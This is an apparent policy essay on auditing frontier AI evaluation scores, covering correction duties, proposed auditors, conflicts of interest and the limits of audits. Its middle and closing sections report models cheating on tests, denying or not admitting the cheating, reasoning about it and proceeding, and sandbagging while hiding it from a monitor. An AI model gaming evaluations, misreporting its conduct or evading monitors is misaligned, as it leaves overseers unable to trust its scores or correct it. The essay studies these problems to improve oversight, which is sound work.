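A duty to correct would address errors that people have already noticed, such as the conflicting figures in the 2024 report on o1. The EU code requires signatories to update their report to the AI Office if there are signs that their risk assessment is materially inaccurate, but the public may see only a summary. The California and New York provisions on false statements do not require a company to correct a figure that was reasonable when published. A useful correction would give the old score, the new score, the reason for the change, and any decision that relied on the old score.

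### Who would do the auditing

Several groups have proposed audit requirements. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors with access to non-public information, supervised by a non-profit "auditor of auditors" approved by the government. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for all leading developers. The second, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, gives auditors more access and has them rely less on what the company tells them. Only the fourth would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

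The paper covers much more than test scores, including security against theft and how companies make safety decisions. An auditor with a fixed budget who reviews a whole company will read fewer transcripts, which weakens the check on score integrity. But an auditor who looks only at scores would not learn that a company had ignored them.

Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, the institute had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January, partly from employees of leading AI companies. Several of his co-authors on the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations. They know the practical problems well, but their employers could gain work or influence if audits became compulsory.

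A draft bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits and security testing, as De Mooy notes in Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies.

The Federation of American Scientists' plan, by Mingyan Liu, concerns only the NSA's classified process. Its assessors would be federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit or university-run institutes that work mainly for the government. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The full text, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), describes the following process:

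1. The agencies named in the executive order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a research centre.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps the full logs and code versions.
4. The centre reports that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is undetermined.
5. The NSA director makes the final decision.

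Two features of the plan would help with score errors. Keeping logs would let someone check for cheating later, and the assessor can return a verdict of "undetermined" when cheated or interrupted runs mean the score could fall on either side of the threshold. METR had to reach a judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol without such a category.

The plan separates the tester from the official who decides, but it doesn't make the tester fully independent. The centres depend on money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. If the NSA wanted a low threshold to get early access to more models, a centre might hesitate to report that a score was too high. The plan itself describes the centres as "not perfectly insulated". The agencies would still write the benchmarks, and the centres would check models against them with no stated duty to check the tasks themselves. The process also has no step at which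 the developer can point out a mistake. Brundage and colleagues include such a step in their process, but limit it to factual errors so that the company can't negotiate the conclusions.

It would be simpler to give the job to CAISI, the civilian centre that already tests models. Liu objects that CAISI has too little money and staff to test enough models in 30 days, and that the order keeps authority with national security agencies. The first objection is a matter of budget, since the plan needs $30–75 million in its first year, at least three times what CAISI has.

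### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

An auditor who depends on a company for access has a reason to avoid upsetting it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers.

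The more familiar conflict of interest is financial. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses its auditor, who will want to be hired again next year. Brundage and colleagues suggest new ways of paying auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditing firms and AI companies, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor.

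A legal right of access would probably do more to make scores trustworthy than any of these payment rules, because even a well-paid auditor can't find anything without the transcripts. An auditor with a right to see them can at least publish what they contain. The EU code provides some of this access. After release, signatories have to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

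### What auditors can't rely on

An audit cannot rely on asking the model whether it cheated. When AISI asked, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

A model's written reasoning is not reliable evidence either. AISI found that models often did not reason about the cheating at all, and that some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is therefore hardly any evidence of honesty, though a written plan to look up the flag is good evidence of cheating. AISI also left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning, so even a government evaluator can lack evidence that the developer holds.

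AISI uses an AI monitor to check the record of a model's reasoning and actions. It estimated how much cheating the monitor misses by testing it on cases that staff had already identified by hand. This method is sensible, but it probably makes the monitor look better than it is, since cases that people can spot are likely to be easier for the monitor to catch than those they can't. AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect, and that faster releases may leave evaluators too little time to verify their results.

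Thirty days is already tight, because the EU code suggests at least 20 business days to design, debug, run and analyse most tests, and 30 calendar days contain only 20 to 22 weekdays. An assessor who found a serious loophole in the third week would have almost no time to close it and run the tasks again. Liu's staffing estimates imply that one evaluation would take one person a little over a year, so finishing in 30 days would take 12 to 16 people working full time. Assessors could save time by preparing their harness on an earlier version of the model and by getting the developer's transcripts on the first day.

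Secrecy slows all of this because every reviewer of a classified test needs a security clearance. It also rules out the kind of outside help that SWE-bench got. When users discovered that models could find answers in a project's version history, others could go through the published logs and work out how much the loophole had affected the rankings. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private.

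### What regulators could require now

Developers could meet about half of the requirements immediately, because they already know which version they tested, which safeguards were on, how many attempts they allowed and how many tokens each run used. They can also keep transcripts, calculate margins of error and correct mistakes. CAISI and AISI have shown that transcript review finds cheating. New York's oversight office could ask for these details under its existing powers, and other regulators could treat a score without them as incomplete.

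The evidence supports requiring evaluators to rerun tasks on which a model cheated when the outcome could change a decision. There isn't enough evidence to set one standard prompt for everyone, because the main study gave each model only one attempt per task under each instruction. Testing separately with safeguards on and off is also well established, but it requires the developer to supply a version without safeguards.

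Other parts of an audit remain untested. No published study shows that an auditor can reliably catch a model that underperforms on purpose. In OpenAI's own test, a monitor missed most of this sandbagging when GPT-6 Astra tried to hide it. No one has shown how an outsider could confirm, without trusting the developer, that the public version of a closed model has the same weights as the tested version. We also don't know whether audits lead to better decisions. The first compulsory audits in Illinois won't begin until 2028, and they may not cover test scores.

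Liu suggests a one-year pilot if the government can't fund the full plan. To test the auditors as well as the models, organisers could plant known errors, such as a leaked flag or a harness that stops too early, and count how many the auditors find. They could also ask officials to record a provisional decision before each audit and a final one afterwards. But one year may be too short to show whether audits change decisions. If one audit in 20 changes a decision, a pilot with 20 audits would still have a 36% chance of changing none.
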